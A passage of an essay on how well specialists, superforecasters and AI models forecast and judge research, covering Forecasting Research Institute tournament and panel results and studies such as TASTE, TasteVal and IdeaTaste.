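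The tournament also gave a reason to be cautious about estimates of small probabilities in general. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. Even a much smaller effect would matter for a figure like Carlsmith's 5%.

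### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the actual results in AI would be:

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
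| Scores on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialist knowledge clearly helped on these questions. The specialists gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability, though even they mostly expected something slower.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology,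 and AI was the field that advanced faster than either group expected. Some of the specialists' advantage on AI may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their own technology, which happened to be justified.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. This is decent evidence for the defence that Ballantyne doubts. Superforecasters seem to have a skill that works in fields they don't know, at least for questions that resolve within two or three years.

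The skill is modest, though. The typical individual in either group beat neither a rule that assumed nothing would change nor one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't beat the trend. Cotra also failed to beat a trend when she adjusted the published one for algorithms in the wrong direction.

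None of this shows whom to believe about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk. *Is it so much to ask* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports results from a newer panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, which the institute surveys regularly. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved, leaving them almost in agreement,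 mostly because the superforecasters, who had known less about AI, learned from events and raised their ratings.

The panel also forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens this century, the median specialist said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Their shorter-term forecasts are more revealing. The median specialist expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours only in 2030, which implies one doubling about every three years. The horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, from 15 minutes in March 2025 to the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported for a new Anthropic model on 8 May 2026, before the survey closed. The superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

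A slowdown is possible, but someone defending that forecast in a report would have had to explain why they expected one. Survey respondents don't have to, and each of their numbers can look reasonable by itself. This is the main limit on what such studies can show about generalist researchers. Superforecasters give probabilities for questions that somebody else has written, while an author like Cotra first has to work out which quantities matter and how they fit together, then spend months on them. Karger makes the related point that policymakers can't do much with a bare number from a group of strangers and would rather have an analyst explain what drives it.

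Nobody has asked several specialists and several generalists to write competing reports on the same question and then checked who was right. The closest comparison is between Cotra's and the tournament superforecasters' predictions of the cost of the largest training runs. Cotra was much more accurate. She and the superforecasters were all generalists, but she had studied that question for much longer.

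The Forecasting Research Institute has needed outside checking too. In the first results from its newer panel, readers found an error involving a survey question about other people's later judgements. Titotal explained the error in full. According to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised both its report and its announcement.

### AI as reader and referee

In 2020, a generalist had to find the literature in an unfamiliar field, read it and persuade busy specialists to explain it. An AI model can now find the literature in minutes and do a fair job of reading and explaining it. In Ballantyne's terms, the model gives the generalist the other field's evidence, but it is less clear whether it also gives them the skill to judge that evidence.

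*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, measured something close to that skill. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals for AI safety research that a model had written, from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept only 92 pairs of proposals, in which the scorers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were near chance.

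With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the model couldn't search the web, so neither had given a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different research questions.

Specialists' quick, individual judgements also seem to need checking by a colleague. Agreement among the human researchers was only 53% before any discussion, and rose to 68% after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had set aside the less confident judgements. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

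Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computation each used on experiments to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The problems were fixed in advance, and the model learned something from every experiment.

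That would have helped Cotra more than a faster literature search, because she lacked better measurements of algorithmic progress. A generalist could now largely delegate the measuring to AI agents. But Cotra would first have had to decide that algorithms were more worth studying than hardware prices, the brain or evolution, and she could not have settled that by experiment.

Models still trail people at choosing a research direction. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals for what to do next, then compared these with the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up the right topics and methods, but seldom arrived at the specific approaches that people pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and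 furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. A non-specialist is therefore likely to be impressed by the presentation of the models' proposals, which matters least.

A funder also cannot simply replace the forecaster with an AI system. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still scored higher than every individual AI system on one regularly updated leaderboard. It says there is reason to doubt papers that claim parity with superforecasters, because they mostly test models on events that have already happened, and the models can have access to information about the outcome.

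AI can still make it easy to check other people's work. The Unjournal, a group that publishes expert evaluations of research, evaluated the 2022 tournament's report before a shorter version appeared in a journal. It later asked Claude to compare the two versions and see whether the researchers had followed the evaluators' advice. Claude found that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but that the researchers had not adopted several major suggestions, including more statistical analysis. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might have been wrong and invited the researchers to reply.

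That caution is sensible. The writer who proposed in May 2026 that organisations pay for peer review looked for a company to recommend. One paid service used a well-known academic publisher's name so heavily that the writer mistook the two for the same business, and Google's Gemini gave the same wrong answer. A reader, Clara Torres Latorre, spotted the mistake, and the writer corrected the post.
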